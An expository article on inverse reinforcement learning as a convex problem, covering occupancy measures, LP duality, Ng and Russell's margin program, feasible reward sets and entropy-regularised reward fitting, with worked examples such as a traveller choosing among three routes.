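# Learning rewards from human feedback as a convex problem, and its relation to inverse reinforcement learning

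## What is given, what is sought and why convexity matters

Reward learning infers what people want from what they do or what they say they prefer, and expresses it as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes observed behaviour and infers a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward function to people's comparisons between outcomes, then uses it to train a system.

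Engineers can also write rewards by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking figure, whose reward adds a term for surviving to a term for moving forward and subtracts a penalty for effort. This works for a simple walker but less well for driving, because hardly anyone could write a formula for good driving, and a careless formula can reward behaviour that helps nobody. But plenty of people can drive, and most passengers can tell which of two trips was better.

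Many rewards usually fit the same evidence, so a method needs a rule for picking one. A natural rule is to pick the reward under which the person's behaviour falls least short of the best possible. With the right variables, which take some mathematics to find, this becomes a convex optimisation problem, a kind that computers solve reliably.

### The decision problem and the two kinds of data

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition law P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution ν₀ over starting states, a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a driver, the state might include the car's position, its speed and the nearby traffic, and the actions would be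 steering and braking.

A *policy* π is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the *return* of that trajectory is the discounted sum

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The return of a policy is the average of this sum over all the randomness. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so a smaller γ gives later rewards less weight. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, which is ten steps when γ = 0.9. They also recall that a single deterministic policy achieves the highest return from every starting state.

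In the inverse problem, everything in this list except r is available or can be estimated. The evidence about r comes in two forms.

*Demonstrations* are recordings of someone doing the task. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) give the example of a person driving a car. They write that she can plausibly be viewed as maximising some reward that depends on a few things, such as her speed, the position of other cars and the terrain. The data are N trajectories of states and actions.

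*Comparisons* record which of two trajectories an evaluator prefers. For example, a passenger takes two trips across town and says which she would rather repeat. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents each comparison as two trajectories and a label y, equal to 1 or 2, that marks the preferred one. The passenger doesn't need to know how to drive, but she gives only one judgment per pair of trips, while a demonstrator chooses one action over all the other available actions at every step.

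Nobody observes the reward in either case, but the return of a known trajectory is a weighted sum of the unknown numbers r(s,a), with known weights. If the passenger never makes mistakes, "the first trip was better" is therefore a linear inequality in r. Real evaluators make mistakes, and most methods allow for this with a probability model of choice, usually the Bradley–Terry model.

### Occupancy measures

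A policy is an awkward thing to optimise over, because an early action changes which later decisions come up at all. The remedy is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The *occupancy measure* of π is

μ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. The factor 1−γ makes the entries sum to one. (Syed and colleagues leave it out, so their entries are expected discounted visits and sum to 1/(1−γ).)

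Which tables of numbers are occupancy measures of some policy? Time spent in a state s′ has two origins. The process may start there, which contributes (1−γ)ν₀(s′). Otherwise it arrived from some state and action one step earlier, and that one step costs a factor of γ. So for every state s′

Σ_a μ(s′,a) = (1−γ) ν₀(s′) + γ Σ_s Σ_a P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a), with every μ(s,a) ≥ 0.

These are the *Bellman flow constraints*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) interprets them as conservation of flow, meaning that the discounted rate at which the process enters a state equals the rate at which it leaves. There is one linear equation per state. Together with the requirement that no entry be negative, these equations define a polytope M, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this description to Kallenberg (1994). The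 corners of M correspond to the policies without randomness.

The constraints turn out to be exactly enough. Syed and colleagues prove that every μ satisfying them is the occupancy measure of a policy, and that one recovers the policy by dividing:

π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σ_a′ μ(s,a′).

The division is undefined in a state that the policy never visits, and any choice of actions there gives the same occupancy measure. Policies and occupancy measures therefore match one to one only if every policy visits every state. This condition matters again when someone uses a demonstrator's behaviour to infer rewards in states the demonstrator never visited.

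In these variables the return is as simple as it could be. Multiply each reward by the share of time spent earning it and add up:

⟨r, μ⟩ = Σ_s Σ_a r(s,a) μ(s,a).

⟨r, μ⟩ equals 1−γ times the expected discounted sum of rewards. The rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies, so ⟨r, μ⟩ can also be called the return. The return is linear in each of the reward r and the occupancy measure μ when the other is fixed. It is not linear, or even convex, in r and μ jointly, because it multiplies them. Methods that adjust a reward and a policy at the same time have to account for this lack of joint convexity.

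The natural way to estimate a demonstrator's occupancy measure μ_E is to count. Kim and colleagues take the fraction of trajectories in which the pair (s,a) occurs at step t, weight it by (1−γ)γ^t, and sum over steps. Because recordings are finite, this estimate omits the mass from steps after they end, which is about 12% of the total for twenty-step trajectories at γ = 0.9.

### Convexity and the policy linear program

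A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A function f is *convex* if its graph never rises above the chord between two points on it:

f(θx + (1−θ)y) ≤ θ f(x) + (1−θ) f(y) for all θ between 0 and 1.

A function f is concave if −f is convex, and linear functions are both. A *convex problem* minimises a convex function (or maximises a concave one) subject to linear equations and to inequalities that require a convex function to be at most zero. The simplest case is a linear program, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear.

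Searching for a good policy over action probabilities is not a convex problem. Suppose a driver earns a reward of 1 only by turning right at two successive junctions, and a left turn at the first means she never reaches the second. If she turns right with probability p at the first and q at the second, her average reward is pq, ignoring discounting. Always turning left earns 0 and always turning right earns 1. The policy halfway between them, p = q = ½, earns ¼, which is less than their average of ½, so the objective lies below the chord. Worse, at p = q = 0, changing either probability alone leaves the reward at 0. The gradient there is zero, so gradient ascent started at that point does not move.

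Averaging the two occupancy measures instead gives a return of exactly ½, because the return is linear in μ. This average corresponds to tossing a coin at the start of the trip to choose one of the two plans, then following it throughout. The division rule converts the average back into an ordinary policy that turns right half the time at the first junction and always at the second, since only the always-right plan reaches the second junction. Syed and colleagues use this conversion to replace any random choice among policies with a single policy that has the same return.

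The best policy for a known reward therefore solves a linear program:

maximise ⟨r, μ⟩ over μ in M.

Every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, built from the same numbers. Here the partner searches over values v(s), one for each state:

minimise (1−γ) Σ_s ν₀(s) v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

(Most authors name them the other way round, with the value program as the primal and the occupancy program as its dual. Nothing hangs on it.) The constraint requires v(s) to be at least what any action brings now plus the discounted value of where it leads. To see how the programs fit together, take any v that satisfies the constraints and any μ in M, multiply each constraint by μ(s,a) and add them all up. The flow equations collapse the terms in v, and what remains is

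⟨r, μ⟩ ≤ (1−γ) Σ_s ν₀(s) v(s).

So every admissible v gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. The lowest such bound equals the highest return, and the v that gives this bound is the optimal value function.

Planning in small problems doesn't require the linear program. Chi and colleagues describe value iteration, a simple repeated update that cuts the error by a factor of γ each time and reaches the global optimum without relying on convexity. They add that even direct search over policies is often easier than its non-concave objective would suggest. The occupancy form matters here because it makes the return linear in the reward, which is the unknown in the inverse problem.

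*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) classifies the trick as "hidden convexity", meaning that a problem becomes convex after an invertible change of variables, and warns that in many cases the change of variables is unavailable or hard to compute. The occupancy measure has an entry for every pair of state and action, so the table is small for a grid of a few hundred squares but far too large to write down for all possible paragraphs of English.

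### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem for MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000): extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In words, find a reward under which the demonstrator does at least as well as she would have done with any other policy. In symbols, find r such that

⟨r, μ_E⟩ ≥ ⟨r, μ⟩ for every μ in M.

For each fixed μ, this is one linear inequality in r, so the rewards that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex set. Checking the corners of M is enough, but M can have many corners. Ten states with four actions each already allow more than a million deterministic policies.

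An equivalent statement uses a single number. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define the suboptimality gap of the demonstrator under r as

max over μ in M of ⟨r, μ⟩, minus ⟨r, μ_E⟩.

This gap, called the *suboptimality loss*, is never negative, and it is zero exactly when r solves the inverse problem. It is also convex in r. Its first term is a maximum of linear functions, which is always convex, like the upper edge of a set of crossing lines, and subtracting a linear term keeps it convex. Minimising the loss means choosing the reward under which the demonstrator lost least, which is the rule from the start of this discussion. Unlike the list of inequalities, it still gives a sensible answer when she was not optimal under any reward in the class being considered.

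The reward r = 0 always solves the problem, because it makes both sides of every inequality zero and the loss zero, which is its minimum. Any constant reward also solves it, since every occupancy measure sums to one and every policy therefore earns that constant. Such rewards are called *degenerate* because they make all behaviour optimal, so they can't explain why one behaviour was chosen over another.

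### What convexity buys, and what it does not

The main benefit of convexity is that every local minimum is also a global minimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe give a short proof in *Convex Optimization*. Suppose x is the best point in its neighbourhood, but some admissible point y further away has a lower value. Every point on the line segment from x to y, other than x itself, is then admissible and, by convexity, has a strictly lower value than x. Some of these points are arbitrarily close to x, which contradicts the assumption that x is the best point in its neighbourhood. An algorithm can therefore stop when no nearby point is better.

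*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) gives a practical reason for wanting convexity. Psychologists and neuroscientists use IRL to estimate the rewards behind the behaviour of animals and people, then base further analyses and experiments on the estimate. Most IRL formulations are nonconvex, so the estimate, and any work based on it, may depend on where the search began. The convex version is also quick, solving a grid of 256 squares in 1.65 seconds. Zhu and colleagues say other methods take minutes, but that figure is their general impression rather than the result of a timed comparison.

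Convexity also lets us use duality to certify how close a solution is to optimal. A local search on a nonconvex problem gives no such information, as Boyd and Vandenberghe point out. If a candidate policy earns 0.90 under some reward and an admissible v gives an upper bound of 0.92, the policy is within 0.02 of the best. Anyone can confirm this by checking the inequalities, without rerunning the solver or trusting whoever ran it. The same check bounds how much a demonstrator can have lost under a proposed reward.

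The set of minimisers of a convex problem is itself convex, but it may be a whole region rather than a single point. Two correct solvers will therefore agree on the lowest value of the loss, but they may return different rewards that attain it, and one of them may return zero. Singling out one reward requires a further condition, usually strict convexity, which means that the graph of the loss lies strictly below its chords. More data of the same kind will not resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, a point they trace to Russell in 1998.

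Solving the convex problem also doesn't guarantee the true reward, and the answer can be badly wrong. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the demonstrator wants to be in state 1. In the first version, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever she does, so her behaviour fits −r as well as it fits the true reward r. In the second, one action in one state slightly influences the next state, and −r still fits with an error that shrinks along with that influence. Someone who solved the convex problem correctly to a sensible tolerance could still recover a reward with the wrong sign, because the data don't distinguish r from −r at that tolerance. In a third version, where actions do control the state, that reward sends the agent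 out of state 1 at every opportunity.

### A traveller with three routes

For example, a traveller makes the same journey every day and chooses among three routes. One saves time, one saves money, and the third does neither but may be more scenic. Over many days, she takes them with the following frequencies.

| Route | Time saved | Money saved | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
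| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

There is a single state, since she faces the same choice every morning whatever she did the day before. The flow constraints therefore reduce to requiring that the three entries of μ sum to one. The occupancy measure is the policy, and the polytope M is a triangle whose corners are "always route 1", "always route 2" and "always route 3". The demonstrator's occupancy measure, μ_E = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), lies inside this triangle.

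In general, the unknown reward consists of three numbers, one per route. If it depends only on the two features, it consists of two numbers, a weight w₁ on time saved and a weight w₂ on money saved. The routes are then worth w₁, w₂ and 0, and the traveller's return is 0.6w₁ + 0.3w₂.

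## Finding a reward that makes the demonstrator exactly optimal

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper also gave the first method for solving the inverse problem. They assumed that the learner knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's whole policy, including what she would do in states where nobody has observed her. They also assumed that this policy is exactly optimal. The reward must then satisfy a short list of linear inequalities, and a linear program can choose among the rewards that satisfy them.

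### From the Bellman condition to linear inequalities

Take a reward r(s) that depends only on the state, and a demonstrator who has one fixed action for each state. Let P_E be the matrix of transition probabilities under her policy, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let P_a be the same matrix for someone who always takes action a. The demonstrator's value in a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever she goes next. Written for all states at once,

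v = r + γ P_E v, and therefore v = (I − γP_E)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. Her values are therefore a linear function of the unknown rewards.

The Bellman optimality condition states that a policy is optimal from every state exactly when no single change of action, followed by a return to the policy, improves on it. The reward in the current state is the same whichever action she takes, so only the next state matters. The condition becomes P_E v ≥ P_a v in every state, for every action a. Substituting for v gives Ng and Russell's inequalities:

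(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

Everything to the left of r is known. Ten states with four actions each give only 30 inequalities, because the condition checks one step at a time instead of comparing whole policies.

For example, suppose a cat can go to the kitchen or the hall at every step, and it always goes to the kitchen. Its value is r_K/(1−γ) in the kitchen and r_H + γr_K/(1−γ) in the hall. The difference is r_K − r_H, so all the inequalities reduce to r_K ≥ r_H. From the cat's behaviour, we can infer only that the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the hall's.

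Each inequality has zero on its right-hand side, so the rewards that satisfy all of them form a *convex cone*, which means that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another. The cone contains every constant reward, since a constant makes all next states equally good. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) proves that the solutions still form a convex cone containing the constants when states and actions vary continuously, as they do for a robot arm.

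### Choosing one reward from the cone

Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the demonstrator's action wins clearly. Let d_a(s) be the left-hand side of the inequality for state s and action a. It measures how much better the demonstrator's next state is, on average, than the one a would lead to. Their program is

maximise Σ_s min_a d_a(s) − λ Σ_s |r(s)|, subject to d_a(s) ≥ 0 and |r(s)| ≤ r_max,

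where the minimum runs over the actions she does not take. The first term is the *margin* over the next best action, added up over states. A constant reward has a margin of zero, so it loses to any reward with a large enough margin. The second term is an *ℓ1 penalty* with weight λ, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. The bound r_max is necessary because doubling r doubles the margin, and without a bound the program could have no best answer. It affects only the scale of the result.

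The ℓ1 penalty also determines the additive constant. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the margins, so the optimal solution has the shift that minimizes the sum of the rewards' absolute values. This shift makes the median reward zero, unless the bound prevents it.

Margin and sparsity are the analyst's preferences among explanations, and the demonstrator's behaviour provides no evidence for either. According to The Gradient's 2018 introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell acknowledged that other criteria might also be useful. Qiao and Beling (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, use a prior instead. The analyst specifies a best guess at the reward and a degree of confidence in it, and the program finds the reward closest to that guess within the cone. This is also a convex problem, but if the guess is zero, the solution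 is again r = 0 or something arbitrarily close to it.

### Solving the program with standard software

The minimum over actions makes the objective nonlinear. Zhu and colleagues replace the minimum with a variable m(s) for each state (they work with its negative) and require m(s) ≤ d_a(s) for every other action a. Maximising the sum of the m(s) raises each one to the smallest d_a(s), so the solution stays the same. With n states and k actions, this gives 2nk linear inequalities, or 2,560 for a grid of 256 squares and five actions. The program takes about thirty lines of CVXPY, a Python package that accepts problems in nearly mathematical notation, checks that they are convex and passes them to a solver.

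The user still has to choose λ. Doubling r doubles both the margin and the penalty, so if some admissible reward has a margin larger than its penalty, scaling it up improves the objective until the reward reaches its bound. Otherwise, the solution is r = 0. For the cat, the total margin is 2(r_K − r_H), so each unit of absolute reward adds at most two units of margin and λ units of penalty. The program therefore returns r_K = r_max and r_H = −r_max when λ is below 2, and zero for both when λ is above 2.

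Zhu and colleagues derive a general formula for λ_max, the weight at or above which r = 0 is an optimal answer. The formula uses *subgradients*, which are the slopes of flat surfaces that touch a convex function from below. Each subgradient of the negative margin at r = 0 has a largest absolute entry, and λ_max is the smallest of these values. The cat's margin has a single slope, with entries 2 and −2, so the formula again gives 2.

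They use bisection instead of the formula to find the sparsest useful reward just below this threshold. They start with a lower and an upper limit for λ and solve the program at the midpoint. If the best objective value is zero, λ is too large and the midpoint becomes the new upper limit. Otherwise it becomes the new lower limit. The search ends when the limits nearly meet and the current answer is not zero.

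### Two tests on grids

In the first test, an agent on a 16 by 16 grid can move left, right, up or down, or stay, and each step has a 10% chance of going in a random direction instead. Zhu and colleagues gave the program the complete optimal policy for a known reward, with λ = 2 and r_max = 100. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one. A similarity of 1 means the two rewards are the same up to a positive factor, and a random reward scores about 0.

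The best policy under the recovered reward matched the demonstrator's action in 94% of squares. Because the constraints make the demonstrator optimal everywhere, the mismatches in the other 15 or so squares must be either ties, where another action is just as good as hers under the recovered reward, or the result of rounding in the solver. An agent trained on this reward would have no reason to copy her in the tied squares. The test was also about as favourable as possible, since the demonstrator was flawless and her action was known in every square.

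In the second test, the demonstrator's goal keeps changing. A "greedy snake" chases a reward on a 48 by 48 grid, and each time it reaches the reward, a new one appears at a random square. The snake may move left through a square while chasing one reward and right through the same square while chasing the next. Few rewards, if any, make both moves optimal, so a program that requires optimality across the whole recording tends to return r = 0. Zhu and colleagues point out that animals in behavioural experiments also often pursue a series of subgoals.

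To fix this, they cut the recording wherever the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each piece. Within a piece, they impose the inequalities only on the states that the snake visited, and rescale the transition probabilities among those states so that they sum to one. Over 2,022 actions and 48 changes of goal, the square with the highest estimated reward was always the true goal. The predicted action matched the snake's 94% of the time, and solving all the pieces took 432 milliseconds in total.

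These results depend on the cuts, which the experimenters supplied. Each piece ends when the snake reaches its reward, so taking the last square of each piece would also have found the goal. With real animals, the analyst would first have to estimate when the goal changed, for example with change-point detection.

### The whole set of feasible rewards

Another option is to estimate the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator is optimal, and leave the choice of reward for later. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) take this approach in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) says the idea is implicit in Ng and Russell's paper and credits a 2021 paper by Metelli and co-authors with defining it explicitly.

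Linear programming duality describes this set exactly. Here the reward again depends on the action. The lowest upper bound from the dual program equals the highest return, so a reward is feasible if and only if some admissible v gives a bound equal to the demonstrator's return.

Let e(s,a) ≥ 0 be the amount by which v(s) exceeds r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), the lower limit that the dual program sets for it. The flow equations imply that the bound minus the demonstrator's return is Σ μ_E(s,a) e(s,a). No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if e(s,a) is zero wherever she acts. The feasible rewards are therefore

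r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − e(s,a), with e ≥ 0, and e(s,a) = 0 wherever μ_E(s,a) > 0.

You can build a reward that makes the demonstrator exactly optimal by choosing any number v(s) for each state, then subtracting any non-negative amounts from the rewards for actions she never takes. Metelli and colleagues use the same description for problems with a fixed number of steps.

This formula depends on the demonstrator's behaviour only through which entries of μ_E are positive. As Metelli and colleagues observe, it matters whether she takes an action but not how often, because an optimal policy takes only optimal actions. If she visits all ten states of the earlier example and takes only one action in each, 30 of the amounts e(s,a) remain free. If she sometimes takes every action in each state, all of them must be zero, so the only rewards that fit her behaviour are degenerate ones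 under which every policy earns the same return.

Kamoutsi and colleagues exclude constant rewards from the set by adding a linear equation that requires the amounts e(s,a) to sum to one. If the demonstrator visits every state, a constant reward makes every e(s,a) zero, so it can't satisfy this equation.

Estimating the set takes a lot of data. Metelli and colleagues prove that any method needs on the order of

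(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

samples, where H is the number of steps, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the accuracy and δ is the probability of failure. Making the estimate ten times more accurate therefore takes a hundred times as many samples. Sampling every state and action equally often comes close to this limit. However, this assumes that the learner can ask what happens, and what the demonstrator would do, in any state. *Reward Compatibility*, a 2025 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, describes targets better suited to fixed recordings, namely a smaller set inside the feasible set and a larger one around it.

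Metelli and colleagues also prove that a small error in the transition probabilities changes the feasible set only slightly, provided the reward may depend on state, action and time step. This is not true for rewards that depend only on the state, the kind Ng and Russell used. In one example, the demonstrator's action leads to one of two end states with a probability that is just above one half but is estimated to be just below. The error can reverse which end state must be better. With rewards between −1 and 1, the true and estimated sets stay at least 1 apart however small the error is.

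### Exact fitting when choices are noisy

People don't act perfectly. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work. The traveller who splits her days 60/30/10 among three routes worth w₁, w₂ and 0 illustrates the problem.

If all her choices were exactly optimal, the three routes would have equal reward, so w₁ = w₂ = 0. As long as she has taken only route 1, any weights with w₁ ≥ 0 and w₁ ≥ w₂ fit. Her first trip on route 2 requires w₁ = w₂, and her first trip on route 3 requires both weights to be zero. One trip on route 3 in ten years would have the same effect as one every ten days.

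The analyst might therefore keep only her most common choice. The method of Zhu and colleagues needs a single action per state anyway, a limitation listed in *Reinforcement Learning Journal Club*, the slides of a February 2025 talk about the method. Any reward that ranks route 1 first then fits her choice, including the weights (1, 0), (1, 0.99) and (1, −5). The margin here is w₁ − max(w₂, 0), and for any λ between 0 and 1 the program returns w₁ = r_max and w₂ = 0. Under this reward, she doesn't care about money, although she actually takes the money-saving route three times as often as the route that saves nothing.

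Softening the inequalities doesn't fix this. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe replacing the strict constraints with a soft penalty in large problems, in case no available reward makes the demonstrator optimal. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version that sets a target margin of 1 between the demonstrator's action and the alternatives, adds a penalty of C for each unit of shortfall, and keeps the weights small. With route 1 as the traveller's only action and C at least 1, the answer is again (1, 0). The penalty allows for conflicts among the constraints, but the days on route 2 were left out before the program ran.

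The analyst can detect either failure. If the analyst keeps all the choices, the program returns zero however small λ is. The bisection loop that Zhu and colleagues published stops only after it finds a nonzero answer, so it would run forever on such data, and a user should cap the number of rounds. If the analyst keeps only the most common choice, the program gives a definite answer and no warning. The analyst can then check that answer by computing the suboptimality loss with the original frequencies. Under the weights (1, 0), the best return is 1 and the traveller earns 0.6, so the loss is 0.4.

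Among rewards with a difference of 1 between the best and worst route, the demonstrator's smallest loss is 0.1, which occurs when routes 1 and 2 are equally good and route 3 is worse. So no reward that distinguishes between the routes makes her exactly optimal. Kamoutsi and colleagues build a similar check into their program. They rule out constant rewards as before, allow the optimality conditions to fail by up to ε, and minimise ε. In their units, a minimum of ε means the demonstrator is within ε(2−γ)/(1−γ) of optimal, or 11ε when γ = 0.9.

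The loss can be large even if the demonstrator makes no mistakes, because the state may leave out something that affects her choices. For example, she might take the scenic route on sunny days, and her choices would be perfectly consistent if the state included the weather.

### Several demonstrators with known error bounds

If the analyst knows roughly how far from optimal people are, exact optimality is unnecessary. In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator k a bound ε_k on her suboptimality loss and keep every reward that respects all the bounds. By duality, this means that a single v must satisfy the usual constraints and also

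(1−γ) Σ_s ν₀(s) v(s) − ⟨r, μ_k⟩ ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

They fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. Each new demonstrator adds one linear inequality, which removes from the set any reward that would give her a loss above her bound. If the set contains no such reward, it stays the same.

Together, the demonstrators can reveal more than any one of them knows. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and behaved as if the others did not exist. The researchers measured how much a traveller who knew every portal would lose under the estimated reward. This loss averaged 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. A maximum-entropy method, which fits a model of noisy choice to the pooled data, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. When later demonstrators knew more portals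 than earlier ones, and the last knew them all, the loss fell from 0.428 to 0.002 for the first method and from 0.594 to 0.330 for the maximum-entropy method.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that call for five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls for the rest. The trained model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get.

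The weak point is that somebody has to supply the bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown bounds as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them gradually. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward without making the program infeasible, because a constant reward satisfies every bound. To avoid constant rewards, they choose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline, such as acting at random. If even this advantage is close to zero, the bounds are probably too tight.

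The traveller's choices show how much the result depends on the bound. When the baseline is a random choice among the three routes, the method gives the following rewards.

| Bound on her loss | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Her behaviour is the same in every row, but depending on the bound, she appears to be indifferent between all three routes, like the first two equally, or care only about the first. The analyst can infer from her route frequencies how much better route 1 is than route 2 only by also assuming something about how often people make small and large mistakes.

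## Adding a regulariser: the convex loss on regularised returns

People don't always take their best action. To model how often they choose another, the analyst assumes that the demonstrator maximises her return minus a regulariser, which is a penalty on policies that put too much probability on a single action. She then sometimes takes worse actions, but less often than better ones, so a few trips on route 3 no longer imply that all three routes are equally good. The suboptimality loss remains convex in the reward.

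### The regularised return

Let h be a strictly convex function of the action probabilities in one state. The usual choice is negative Shannon entropy times a strength τ > 0,

h(π(·|s)) = τ Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is lowest when all actions are equally likely and rises to zero when one action is certain. Averaging h over the states where a policy spends its time gives a penalty on the occupancy measure:

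h̄(μ) = Σ_s ν(s) h(π(·|s)), where ν(s) = Σ_a μ(s,a) and π is the policy that the division rule recovers from μ.

The *regularised return* is then

J(r, μ) = ⟨r, μ⟩ − h̄(μ).

Finding the best policy for a known reward is still a convex problem. Averaging two occupancy measures gives, in each state, a weighted average of the two policies, with weights that depend on how much time each policy spends there. Since h is convex, the penalty on the average is at most the average of the two penalties. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves this for every convex h, and also proves that the penalty is strictly convex in the occupancy measure when h is strictly convex. In that case, exactly one occupancy measure, μ_r, maximises J for a given reward r.

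Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same conclusion from the Bellman recursion. They wanted a common theory for reinforcement learning algorithms that add entropy or similar penalties, often to encourage exploration. Let q(s,a) be the reward for an action plus the discounted value of the next state. Without a penalty, the value of a state is its largest q. With one, it is the maximum over π of Σ_a π(a) q(s,a) − h(π). For Shannon entropy, both the value and the best policy have simple formulas:

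v(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(q(s,a)/τ) and π(a|s) = exp(q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_a′ exp(q(s,a′)/τ).

The policy is called a *softmax*. Each value update multiplies the error by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration, so the penalty doesn't make small problems harder to solve.

The penalty reduces the expected reward ⟨r, μ⟩. Geist and colleagues prove that this reduction is at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of h, which is τ log A for Shannon entropy with A actions. With three routes and τ = 1, the bound is 1.10 per trip, which is large if the routes' rewards are between 0 and 1 but very small if they are in the hundreds.

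### The loss and its gradient

The suboptimality loss keeps its earlier form, with regularised returns in place of ordinary ones:

L(r) = max over μ in M of J(r, μ), minus J(r, μ_E).

For any fixed μ, J(r, μ) is affine in r, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The loss is therefore a maximum of affine functions minus another affine function, so it is convex for the same reason as before. This argument uses no property of h, so it holds for any regulariser. The loss is still zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal.

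To find the gradient, change the reward from r to r′. The policy that was best under r is still available, so

L(r′) ≥ J(r′, μ_r) − J(r′, μ_E) = L(r) + ⟨r′ − r, μ_r − μ_E⟩.

The right-hand side is a plane that touches the loss at r and never rises above it. Because μ_r is the only best occupancy measure, this is the only such plane, and its slope is the gradient:

∇L(r) = μ_r − μ_E.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward is the learner's occupancy measure minus the demonstrator's. Gradient descent lowers the reward for an action if the best policy for the current reward takes it more often than the demonstrator does, and raises the reward if the policy takes it less often.

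The demonstrator's penalty h̄(μ_E) appears in the loss but not in its gradient, so the analyst can find the best reward without knowing the penalty. The analyst still needs it to check whether the final loss is close to zero.

Strict convexity stops constant rewards from fitting every demonstrator. With Shannon entropy, a demonstrator who receives the same reward for everything does strictly better by choosing uniformly at random than by following any other policy, so a constant reward explains only uniformly random behaviour. The loss still doesn't single out one reward, because it stays the same under adding a constant to every reward and under potential shaping, a wider family of changes that a later section covers.

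The analyst has to choose τ before fitting the reward. Multiplying both r and τ by ½ halves the loss, so minimising over both would shrink them towards zero and appear to fit any data perfectly. Behaviour determines only the ratio r/τ, so most authors set τ = 1 and measure rewards in units of τ.

### The traveller's reward

The traveller who splits her days 60/30/10 among three routes has only one state, so the best policy for a reward r is the softmax of r itself. Let τ = 1 and start from r = 0. The best policy then takes each route a third of the time and has a regularised return of log 3, or 1.10. Her own choices have an entropy of 0.90, so the loss is 0.20. The gradient is

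(0.33, 0.33, 0.33) − (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (−0.27, 0.03, 0.23).

One step of size 1 against the gradient gives r = (0.27, −0.03, −0.23), and the softmax of this reward is about (0.43, 0.32, 0.26). More steps bring the policy closer to her frequencies.

| Steps | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.049 |
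| 5 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

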